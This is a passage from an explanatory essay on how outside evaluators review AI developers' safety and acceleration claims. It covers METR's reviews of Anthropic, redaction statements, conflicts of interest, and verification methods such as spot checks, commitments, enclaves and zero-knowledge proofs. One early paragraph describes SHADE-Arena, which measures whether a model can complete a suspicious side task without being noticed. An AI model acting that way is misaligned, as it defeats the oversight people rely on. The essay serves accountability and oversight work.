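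In another private answer, Anthropic told METR that its SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The answer made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to act unnoticed, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had errors nobody had caught.

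Counting redactions therefore measures only what the publisher chose to mark. Readers of Anthropic's report could see five marked gaps that hardly mattered, but they needed METR's review to learn about the failed scans and the flawed experiments. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have included such information. Anthropic's February report on automated research was a more extreme case. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had no specific redactions to comment on but relied substantially on non-public evidence.

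California's SB 53 requires some of this disclosure. Developers publishing safety documents under the law may make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. These duties roughly match METR's criteria of scope and justification. The redaction rule doesn't require developers to state whether their conclusions depend on the missing passages, so the reader or a reviewer with access has to judge materiality.

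### How much a clean report should reassure readers

A review that reports no serious problems is reassuring only if the reviewer could have published any they found. Suppose a reviewer examines 100 AI systems, 20 of which have a serious problem. The reviewer finds 14 of the 20 problems (70%), misses 6, and reports no false ones.

| Share of findings that companies suppress | Clean reports | Clean reports on systems with a serious problem | Chance of a problem, given a clean report |
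|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 6 | 7% |
| Half | 93 | 13 | 14% |
| All | 100 | 20 | 20% |

Without any review, the chance of a serious problem was 20%. A clean report lowers it to 7% if companies can't suppress findings, but leaves it unchanged if they suppress every one. The general formula is

chance of a problem = p × (1 − d(1 − s)) / (1 − p × d(1 − s))

where p is the chance before the review, d is the share of problems the reviewer finds and s is the share of findings that companies suppress. A reader who needs the chance to be below 10% can tolerate the suppression of only about a fifth of findings.

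In this example, the right to publish matters more than extra skill. If companies suppress half of the findings, replacing the reviewer with one who finds 90% of problems lowers the chance only from 14% to 12%. Keeping the original reviewer but ending suppression lowers it to 7%. Readers rarely know s, the share of findings suppressed, but they can often find out what the agreement allowed the company to do and use that to choose the most realistic row of the table.

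A redaction statement, which is a reviewer's public note on whether anyone removed information and whether the conclusions depended on it, can restore some of the lost value. Suppose that companies suppress half of the findings, and that for ordinary commercial reasons they also remove important evidence from the reports on 20 of the 80 systems with no problem. Honest redaction statements would let readers separate the 93 apparently clean reports, which otherwise look alike, into 66 that lost no important evidence and 27 that lost some. The chance of a serious problem is 9% in the first group and 26% in the second. A statement that important evidence is missing therefore justifies more caution, even though most of the systems in that group have no serious problem.

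### The terms of METR's Frontier Risk Report

A redaction statement can be narrower than it looks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions.

METR explained that the companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and that it mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It called this a subjective judgment and acknowledged that it hadn't noted the removal of several details that supported its key claims.

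METR also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It still stood by its conclusions. These admissions should make readers more cautious about small omissions, but they are also a reason to trust the statement, since METR could have kept quiet.

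However, the companies had no right to approve the report as a whole. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to comments.

Companies could also leave the exercise silently at any point before approving the use of their non-public information. Unlike suppressing a finding, this makes problems look rarer without making clean reports less reliable. Suppose that in the example above, companies withdraw half of the 14 systems in which the reviewer found a problem. Readers then see 93 reports. Of the 86 clean ones, 6 are wrong, so the chance of a problem after a clean report is still 7%. But readers who used the reports to estimate how common serious problems are would count 7 in 93 instead of 14 in 100. Publishing the list of participants at the start would prevent this, because readers would notice if one later disappeared.

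### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much deeper access for its assessment, published on 5 November 2026, of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, and the redactions were much more important. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

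Anthropic could still decline individual requests. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. METR instead placed them on the same timeline as public models by using their internal benchmark scores and the dates when most employees gained access to them.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding the newer internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure published earlier, to about 1.9. With public models alone, a reader could still have argued that Anthropic had made a single jump with its Mythos model and then continued at the old rate.

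The figure of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast that score has grown since October 2025 with how fast it grew in the preceding period. At 1.9 times the earlier rate, a year brings about as much progress as 23 months did before.

| Estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times the earlier rate |
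| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and not, for example, the choice of which models to include. The result with all developers' models, 1.4, falls outside the interval. Changing the assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed could also move the estimate to between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The choice of method therefore affects the estimate at least as much as measurement error does.

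METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher at Anthropic said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR's team was not unanimous about the estimates, which apply only to well-specified tasks, the kind that a program or another model can grade.

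METR stated prominently that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It could disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and say whether any findings depended significantly on the missing information. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the missing items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

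By METR's own four criteria, this case is very different from the review of Opus 4.6. The missing material included most of the best evidence and was important to the conclusions. METR reported Anthropic's justification, that the information could help other developers go faster, but Brinsa notes that METR did not endorse it. On the balance of interests, METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

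Redaction can also leave readers looking at the weakest evidence. One striking number that remained public came from informal Slack polls, which Anthropic employees answered with emoji. On average, they said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Faster individual work also may not speed up research as a whole by the same amount, because an employee who can prepare an experiment 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for the training run.

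The assessment also had gaps that were not redactions. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between improving capabilities and improving safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. A redaction statement that covers only deleted text would not disclose a change like this, so readers should also compare what a review set out to examine with what it reports.

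METR disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic during the work and had declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

On the same day, METR published a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on Anthropic's August report. METR could compare the public version of that report with a private one.

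In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and said this was more likely too high than too low, but then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, and the company's belief that this estimate was probably too high gave the sentence some support. Together, the private remarks implied that the chance of a factor above two was less than half but well above zero. A reader of the public version would reasonably have thought the chance was small.

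METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, only 1.5% short of two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, since most people would round 1.97 to two and the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish between them.

Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's conclusion that the public document "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The difference in wording therefore concerned a conclusion that people might act on.

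The tests in the earlier sections could not have found this difference, because a cautious estimate and an overconfident summary of it can both fit the same published numbers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another kind of check that Anthropic had tried. The company gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The model took 24 minutes, and its review began by noting that a Claude model was assessing Anthropic's work. A check like this could be a quick way to find omissions, but it can't replace an outside reviewer who can publish a disagreement, because the company chose the model, the question and what to do with the answer.

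### What a reader without access may conclude

The redactions in the November assessment didn't affect all of METR's conclusions equally, so it makes sense to take them one at a time.

| METR's conclusion | What readers can examine | Dependence on METR's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models are improving faster than before on well-specified tasks | Benchmark estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, all above 1 | Moderate |
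| The rate has about doubled | The same estimates, including 1.9 and 1.4 | High |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | Remarks from interviews and informal polls | Very high |
| No bottleneck is likely to stop further acceleration soon | Very little, because Anthropic redacted the details | Almost total |

A reader who ignored the hidden evidence would start with an estimate of 1.9 and a range of 1.1 to 2.9. METR, which saw all the evidence, estimated about 2 and said that 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. The ranges aren't strictly comparable, because METR didn't attach a probability to its own, but they are similar enough to suggest that the hidden evidence didn't change the central estimate or reduce the uncertainty much. A reader can therefore use METR's range for the overall acceleration without adjusting much for the redactions.

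The 1.7-fold speedup that the AI 2027 forecasters derived from METR's figures assumes that the share due to AI is 80%, but METR was more confident that AI accounted for a majority than that it accounted for 80%. The speedup would be 1.41-fold at a share of 50% and 1.93-fold at 95%. Readers can't narrow this range, and Brinsa reports that even Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share.

A reader has no good reason to raise their estimate above METR's because of redacted evidence that METR had already taken into account. Mowshowitz took METR to be implying that the published benchmark analysis was only the part of the case it was allowed to make, and that a stronger case existed. METR did say that it had relied on the redacted evidence, but it also wrote that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about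 it.

There is also little reason to suspect that the hidden evidence contradicts the report. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and the company later said it broadly agreed with the findings. This makes it less likely that METR misread the data. But Anthropic's agreement is not independent confirmation, because the company was about to sell shares to the public, and a finding that its products are improving twice as fast may appeal to investors.

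Outsiders may be able to check some of the missing evidence later. When Anthropic releases a model that METR knew only from internal scores, they can run the same benchmarks and see whether the scores were accurate, allowing for any changes the company made before release. This would test the benchmark part of the assessment but not the share due to AI.

### The companies' case for confidentiality

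Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information relevant to the company's safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. These reasons for withholding information deserve to be taken seriously. Anthropic's solution is to give evaluators deep access and let them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

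Anthropic also had a safety argument for the November redactions. The evidence concerned what makes AI research go faster, and publishing it could have helped every other developer speed up their own research. This argument should carry some weight with anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly. Even a bare measurement can help competitors, because laboratories that learn a technique gave a large improvement know where to look.

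Confidentiality can also make a review possible. METR could examine pretraining data, forecasts and the scores of unreleased models because Anthropic knew it could redact them from the published version. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them if they were necessary to get the report.

These arguments apply more strongly to publishing the evidence than to showing it to a few more people in confidence. That distinction is now the subject of a dispute in the UK. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off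 that Anthropic was still assessing.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day that reasons for not publishing material don't justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Byrne is right that the reason Anthropic gave doesn't fully answer a confidential request. The company could argue that every additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and that politicians would struggle with evidence that specialists can't agree on. A second technical reviewer, bound by the same agreement as METR, would address the concern about politicians and could report whether it had reached the same conclusions. In the US, Mowshowitz has backed a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. Cotra (2026) goes further, arguing in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards can't develop while people have to rely on opaque judgment.

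### Who controls what evaluators publish

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the negotiations.

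The companies worried that evaluators working in their offices could take secrets to rivals. One source said the parties had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Neither measure would directly restrict what evaluators publish, although an observer might make employees less frank in interviews. Another person pointed to a harder problem: the information a company considers most valuable may be the same information a reader needs to judge the risk. The November assessment clearly had this problem.

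Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, while OpenAI defended redactions that protect confidential information. These responses support part of the anonymous account.

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. It was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes the terms.

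| Arrangement | What the company can do to a publication |
|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Redact or anonymise its own non-public information, or leave silently before approving its use |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information, though METR can disclose that this happened and whether its findings depended on it |
| Anthropic's agreement with METR, October 2026 | Require narrow redactions, but not veto a report |
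| Anthropic's agreements with other evaluators | Exercise more control, including approval of reports from new evaluators |
| OpenAI's agreements with embedded assessors, November 2026 | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

Two evaluators can therefore examine the same company under different terms. If they are equally competent, a clean report from the one whose findings the company can't block deserves more weight. Readers should check the terms before the conclusion, and should assume that s in the formula could be high if an evaluator hasn't published the terms.

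The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members carry out such evaluations, has tried to set common standards in AEF-1, which covers the minimum conditions for independent work. AEF-1 requires that the company providing the system have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist includes whether any staff working on the evaluation also work for the company or its direct competitors.

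In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that these conditions have serious loopholes. The question about employment covers only people who hold both jobs at once, so it misses those who have recently left the company, worked for it as consultants or received a job offer from it. METR could truthfully answer "No" for its Anthropic assessment even though a team member had been discussing a job there. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

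AEF-1 also leaves a gap around investments by competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the arrangement. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

Bak-Coleman's comparison with scientific journals is persuasive, and adding a period of several years to the employment question would be easy. But calling these evaluations "clearly captured" goes too far. The examples show that evaluators had conflicts, but they don't show that a conflict changed a finding. METR disclosed the job discussions without being prompted by the checklist, and in the same week it said publicly that Anthropic had understated its acceleration.

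A harder problem is that evaluators are under pressure to please companies, because they need to be invited back. Bak-Coleman observes that AEF-1 can't remove this pressure, and METR has admitted to feeling it. Disclosure helps readers allow for the pressure but doesn't reduce it. A legal duty to undergo audits could reduce it, because a company that disliked one report could not refuse the next audit altogether. SB 53 creates no such duty, although it requires developers to state how much third-party evaluators were involved in their risk assessments. Illinois's SB 315 does include rules on audits. How much any such law helps will depend on whether the company chooses the auditor and whether it can cut text from the published findings.

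## Verifying results while the data stay confidential

Embedded evaluators can see a great deal, but readers have to take many of their conclusions on trust. A reviewer who can't get the data published can ask for other ways to verify the results. These range from giving the files to an agreed analyst to producing a mathematical proof that a computer can check, though the more technical methods aren't always more informative.

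### Reanalysis by an agreed third party

In 1993, Harvard researchers who had followed 8,111 adults in six US cities for 14 to 16 years reported that mortality was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used the study in 1997 to support new limits on fine particles in the air. Critics demanded the data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. The dispute later led to a US rule on studies with non-public data.

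Harvard asked the Health Effects Institute to organise an independent reanalysis. The institute typically gets half its money from the EPA and half from makers of vehicles and engines, so neither side could easily dismiss it as the other's ally. The institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes the terms. Thirteen teams applied, and the institute chose one from Canadian universities after checking for ties to the Harvard researchers and for advocacy on the new limits. The analysts got complete access to the original records but had to work in a secure facility and return or destroy their copies afterwards. The Harvard researchers answered questions and could publish comments, but took no part in the analysis. The institute promised to publish all methods and results except the participants' confidential information. METR could promise much less about its November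 assessment of Anthropic.

The auditors drew 250 questionnaires and 250 death certificates at random and compared them with the data file. They found few errors in most of the questionnaire answers, although 5–6% of the entries on exposure to dust and fumes at work were wrong. For two of the death certificates, they assigned the cause of death to a different category from the one in the data file. Their main finding was a programming error that had cut short some participants' follow-up and lost about 1% of the total observation time, mostly in two of the cleaner cities.

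After the audit, the analysts repeated the original calculation and found 28% higher mortality in the most polluted city, close to the published 26%. They then qualified this result using other methods. When they allowed for the general decline in fine particles during the study, the association with mortality fell substantially but remained statistically significant. It also tended to be stronger among people who hadn't finished high school. The institute's review panel added that no single study of this kind can establish that pollution causes deaths.

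The analysts couldn't check everything, because the original air-quality database no longer existed and nobody could find a record, made at the time, of why the researchers had excluded some measurements. The analysts worked out that the exclusion criteria had differed between years. Applying one of these criteria consistently made little difference in most cities but changed Topeka's average for fine particles by 15%.

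The project also covered a larger American Cancer Society study, whose data had a more serious fault. Programming errors had left out 5,421 deaths, almost a tenth of the total, but including them didn't materially change the result. None of the raw pollution data were available, so the team built a replacement dataset from EPA databases and got essentially the same results.

A reanalysis like this can confirm both the calculation and much of the data behind it. Readers still have to trust the analysts, but they can trust the original researchers much less. The main drawback is the delay. Harvard made its request in April 1997, and the report came out in July 2000. Three years is too long for most claims about AI, because the model would be obsolete by then. A reviewer could ask for the audit of records first and the alternative analyses later.

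### Random spot checks

The auditors could learn a lot from 250 questionnaires because a fairly small random sample will usually catch a common error. If a share e of the records are wrong and the reviewer reads n of them, then

chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If 5% of the records are wrong, a reviewer who checks a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If 1% are wrong, the reviewer needs to check 299 for the same chance. As a rule of thumb, the sample size should be 3 divided by the smallest share of errors that would matter.

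The formula assumes a large collection of records and a reviewer who recognises every error. A reviewer who overlooks one error in five would need 74 records instead of 59. In a small collection, fewer records are enough, because each correct record the reviewer reads raises the share of errors among the unread ones.

The sample size should depend on the claim. Suppose the developer in the invented benchmark example lets a reviewer read some transcripts from the 181 tasks it counted as solved. The claim that the model can repair most faults would fail if at least 56 of those successes were false, which would lower the score to half or less. Reading eight random transcripts would give the reviewer a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 56. The claim that the model beat a rival that scored 70% would fail if only seven were false, and the reviewer would need to read 62 transcripts for the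 same chance of finding one. At half an hour per transcript, the first check would take four hours and the second 31.

If all 62 are sound, the reviewer can report with 95% confidence that fewer than seven of the 181 are false. Finding one false success doesn't disprove either claim, but the reviewer would then have to read more transcripts to estimate how many successes are false.

The reviewer must draw the sample, because a developer with ten false successes still has 171 sound ones to choose from. Developers may worry that a reviewer will pick the most embarrassing records. The two sides can avoid this problem by agreeing on a public source of random numbers, such as next week's lottery draw, and a rule for using those numbers to select records.

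A spot check can't find records that are missing from the list. If the developer removed 30 failed tasks before giving the reviewer the list, the 62 transcripts would all look fine.

### Commitments

A developer that knows which records the reviewer has drawn might alter them before handing them over. A commitment, a published cryptographic fingerprint of the data, prevents this.

The developer makes the fingerprint with a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different string, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find a second file that produces the same string. The developer publishes the string before the reviewer draws the sample, and the records the reviewer later receives must match it.

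A Merkle tree is better than a single fingerprint of the whole file, which can be checked only if the developer reveals the whole file. The developer fingerprints each record, then each pair of fingerprints, and so on until only one is left, and publishes that one. To show that a record was in the original set while keeping the others secret, the developer reveals that record and the neighbouring fingerprint at each level (about eight short strings for 250 records).

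The developer should also add a long random string to each record before making its fingerprint. Without the string, an outsider who had the fingerprint for task 17 could make fingerprints for "task 17: passed" and "task 17: failed" and see which one matched.

Commitments take almost no effort to make, and readers can check them without trusting anyone. However, they show only that the data haven't changed since the commitment was published, so the date is important. If the developer had published a commitment to all 280 original tasks before running the model, it couldn't have quietly dropped 30 afterwards. A commitment published after the test would have covered only the remaining 250.

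The same combination of commitments and random checks can also verify the steps of a computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model's operator commits to the intermediate values of a run, then reveals those along a few randomly chosen paths. In a test on a language model with 7 billion parameters, this was much faster than proving the entire computation. Because only some paths are checked, a false step can go undetected.

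### Sending the analysis to the data

When a reviewer wants to analyse every record but the holder won't let any records leave its computers, the reviewer can write a program and ask the holder to run it.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, tried this with OpenMined, which develops privacy software. EleutherAI held a private dataset of more than 200,000 documents for training a language model, and an evaluator wanted to know whether it contained information about certain biological agents. The project used three fairly harmless agents to stand in for dangerous pathogens. The evaluator received mock data in the same format as the real documents, wrote a search program, and tested it on the mock data. EleutherAI read the program, ran it on the real documents, inspected the results, and released a summary.

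The search for a soil bacterium found 79% of the relevant documents, and 79% of the documents it returned were relevant. The search for influenza found only 57%, and about four in five of the documents it returned were irrelevant. The project could calculate these figures because it already knew which documents were relevant. An evaluator who searches an unfamiliar dataset can't calculate them, and might take a failed search as evidence that the dangerous material isn't there. EleutherAI therefore recommends that evaluators measure how well their method works before they use it on hidden data.

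The software is free, so the holder mainly needs staff time to read the program. But the evaluator has to trust the holder almost completely. EleutherAI acknowledged that evaluators need more assurance that the holder ran the program as written and on the promised data.

### Sealed computing environments

When one organisation's secret questions are used to test another's secret model, the simplest solution is for both to give their secrets to a host they trust. NIST, the US standards agency, is starting a voluntary programme in which researchers can have their models tested on data they haven't seen, initially for image analysis. This requires no special hardware, but everyone must trust NIST with the data and the models.

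A secure enclave reduces the need to trust the host. It is a sealed part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the computer's operator can't read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how two parties can check an enclave before they send it anything. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise signatures made with that key. When the enclave starts, the chip makes a fingerprint of each layer of software and signs the list of fingerprints, which is called attestation. Each party then builds the same software from its public source code and compares the fingerprints. If they match, the enclave is running exactly the software that both parties have inspected.

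The developer's code for running the model and the evaluator's code for marking the answers may also be secret. Neither side wants to approve a program it can't read, since the program might copy its data and send them out. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. The list includes operations such as adding two arrays of numbers, and excludes any that can send data over a network.

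In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary model. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluators couldn't see the Gemini model's weights and Google couldn't see the evaluators' questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the research institute AVERI used unreleased questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute had tested the method on GPT-2, an old public model, with five rows of a public dataset, so it protected no real secrets.

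Trask and colleagues put the extra computation at less than 5%, citing earlier measurements. The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on machines with a single H100 chip, so it doesn't show how easily the method would work with a model that needs many chips. OpenMined also mentions work by Google's security, legal and engineering staff, so preparation may cost more than computing.

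Both sides still have to trust the companies that make the chips. The lowest layers of software are closed, so outsiders can't rebuild them, and anyone who obtained a chip's secret key could forge its signature. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud provider and the manufacturer would have to collude to defeat the protection. But in the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner, so the evaluators depended heavily on the chip makers' independence from Google. An evaluator worried about this could ask to use another company's cloud.

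Enclaves can also have unintended flaws. In a side-channel attack, for example, an attacker infers secrets from information such as how long a computation takes. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which proposes running safety benchmarks in enclaves, notes that attestation lets people revoke a software version once they discover such a weakness. Anyone relying on an old certificate should therefore check whether its software version is still considered safe.

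An enclave protects the questions, which is valuable when contamination is the main concern. But the evaluator gets back aggregate scores, which may hide errors in marking individual answers. The results also apply only to the model the developer uploaded, which may not be the one it sells.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For the benchmark, the statement could be "The model with this fingerprint, tested on the tasks with this fingerprint and marked by this program, solved 181 of 250." The developer could prove this without publishing the model or the tasks.

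In a common design, the prover writes the computation as a long list of equations, encodes all the intermediate values as polynomials, and publishes a commitment to them. The checker tests the equations at a few random points. This works because two different polynomials of degree at most one million can agree at no more than a million points. If the checker picks a point at random from 10¹⁸ possibilities, a false polynomial has at most a one in a trillion chance of passing. The prover also mixes in random numbers so that the values the checker sees don't reveal the secret ones.

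A hash of the commitment usually determines the random points, so the prover can't choose convenient ones and doesn't need to exchange messages with a checker. The proof is a file that anyone can check.

Until recently, this was far too slow for large language models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that proves that a committed model produced a particular reply. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, describes it as orders of magnitude faster than earlier open-source systems on the same model. The main costs, as reported by Razzaq and by Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, are:

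| Item | FlashProve |
|---|---|
| Largest model reported | Llama 4 Maverick: 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active at a time |
| Longest request | 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments) |
| Speed | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip |
| Committing to the model | About 39 minutes, enough for roughly 16 million requests |
| Size of each proof | 18.78 MB for a 1,024-token request |
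| Time to check a proof | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor |
| Chip time compared with normal use | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

For a benchmark of 250 short questions that use 1,000 tokens each, one chip could produce the proofs in about 38 minutes, and checking them one after another would take a little over an hour. Results on software repair are much harder to prove, because a model may process a million tokens per task as it reads files and runs tests. Even if the limit of 1,024 tokens were removed, proofs for 250 such tasks would take one chip about 26 days at the same speed.

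Spot checks can reduce the computation needed. FlashProve can prove a reply after the model has given it, so a user could ask for proofs of a random 1% of replies. This would add roughly 72% to the provider's chip time, while proving every reply would multiply it by more than 70. If the provider had used a cheaper model for 5% of its replies, asking for proofs of 59 random replies would have a 95% chance of exposing it.

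Anyone checking a result has to trust the mathematics and the checking software, but not the provider's hardware or staff. Anthropic's team used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the protocol works as intended, and wrote one of its two checking programs in Lean. Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. The program that produces the proofs has not been formally verified. A mistake in that program shouldn't let a false proof pass a correct checker, but it might reveal something about the weights.

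FlashProve hides the model's weights from the user but doesn't hide the user's questions from the provider, so it can't replace an enclave when an evaluator needs to keep a test secret. It is more useful for checking whether the model on sale is the one that evaluators tested, a problem that enclaves don't solve. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that participants at a workshop on AI verification considered this use promising because it seems feasible with current methods and has commercial value.

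Not every cryptographic proof keeps data secret. *Sable* (2026) describes a rival system whose proofs reveal some of the model's internal values. This is harmless if the weights are already public, but about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak a secret model's weights.

If a trusted checker can have a copy of the model, rerunning the same inputs may be simpler. This has been difficult because chips round numbers slightly differently, so a rerun can give a slightly different result even when the operator was honest. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce the rounding, so a mismatch would be evidence that the operator ran something else.

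### Correct calculations from bad data

Commitments, enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs can show what someone did with a set of records, but not whether the records are true. Surgisphere could in principle have published a valid zero-knowledge proof that its results followed from its database, even if no hospital had sent it a record. Similarly, a proof that 16 Anthropic employees all chose the lowest option would not have fixed the survey's wording.

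The traditional audit was better at checking whether the data were accurate. For the American Cancer Society study, the auditors checked whether each of 250 participants was alive or dead against a national index of deaths and two other sources. They found no discrepancies, which is good evidence that this part of the data was accurate. No cryptographic method could have provided that evidence without someone consulting those sources.

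In an AI evaluation, unlike in a survey or company accounts, the model can produce the data inside the sealed environment, so an attested run leaves the developer little opportunity to invent answers. But the developer could still do ten attested runs and publish only the best, unless it had to announce each run in advance.

Different doubts about the benchmark score therefore call for different arrangements:

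| Doubt about the score of 181 out of 250 | What the reviewer could ask for | What would still be uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer count failures as successes? | A spot check of 62 transcripts | Up to six false successes |
| Did it drop tasks the model had failed? | A commitment to the task list, published before the test | Whether it ran the test several times |
| Had the model seen the questions? | New secret questions, run in an enclave | Whether the uploaded model is the one on sale |
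| Is the model on sale the one evaluators tested? | Proofs for a random sample of replies | How well the model does on other work |
| Do the tasks resemble ordinary software faults? | An independent expert who can read the tasks | The expert's judgment |

The first four arrangements require the developer to prepare records, software or proofs, while the last only requires the developer to let one software engineer read 250 tasks under a confidentiality agreement. The last arrangement also addresses the most important doubt about the "most software faults" claim.

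## Deciding what the review can conclude

Developers seldom agree to every check a reviewer asks for, so most reviews end with some inputs confirmed and others still unknown. The reviewer then has to say something useful about the claim without going beyond the evidence.

### Two datasets with the same score

Suppose a benchmark has six easy tasks and four hard ones, and the developer reports only that its model solved 60% of them. At least two sets of results fit:

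| | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 10 |
| Dataset B | 3 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 6 of 10 |

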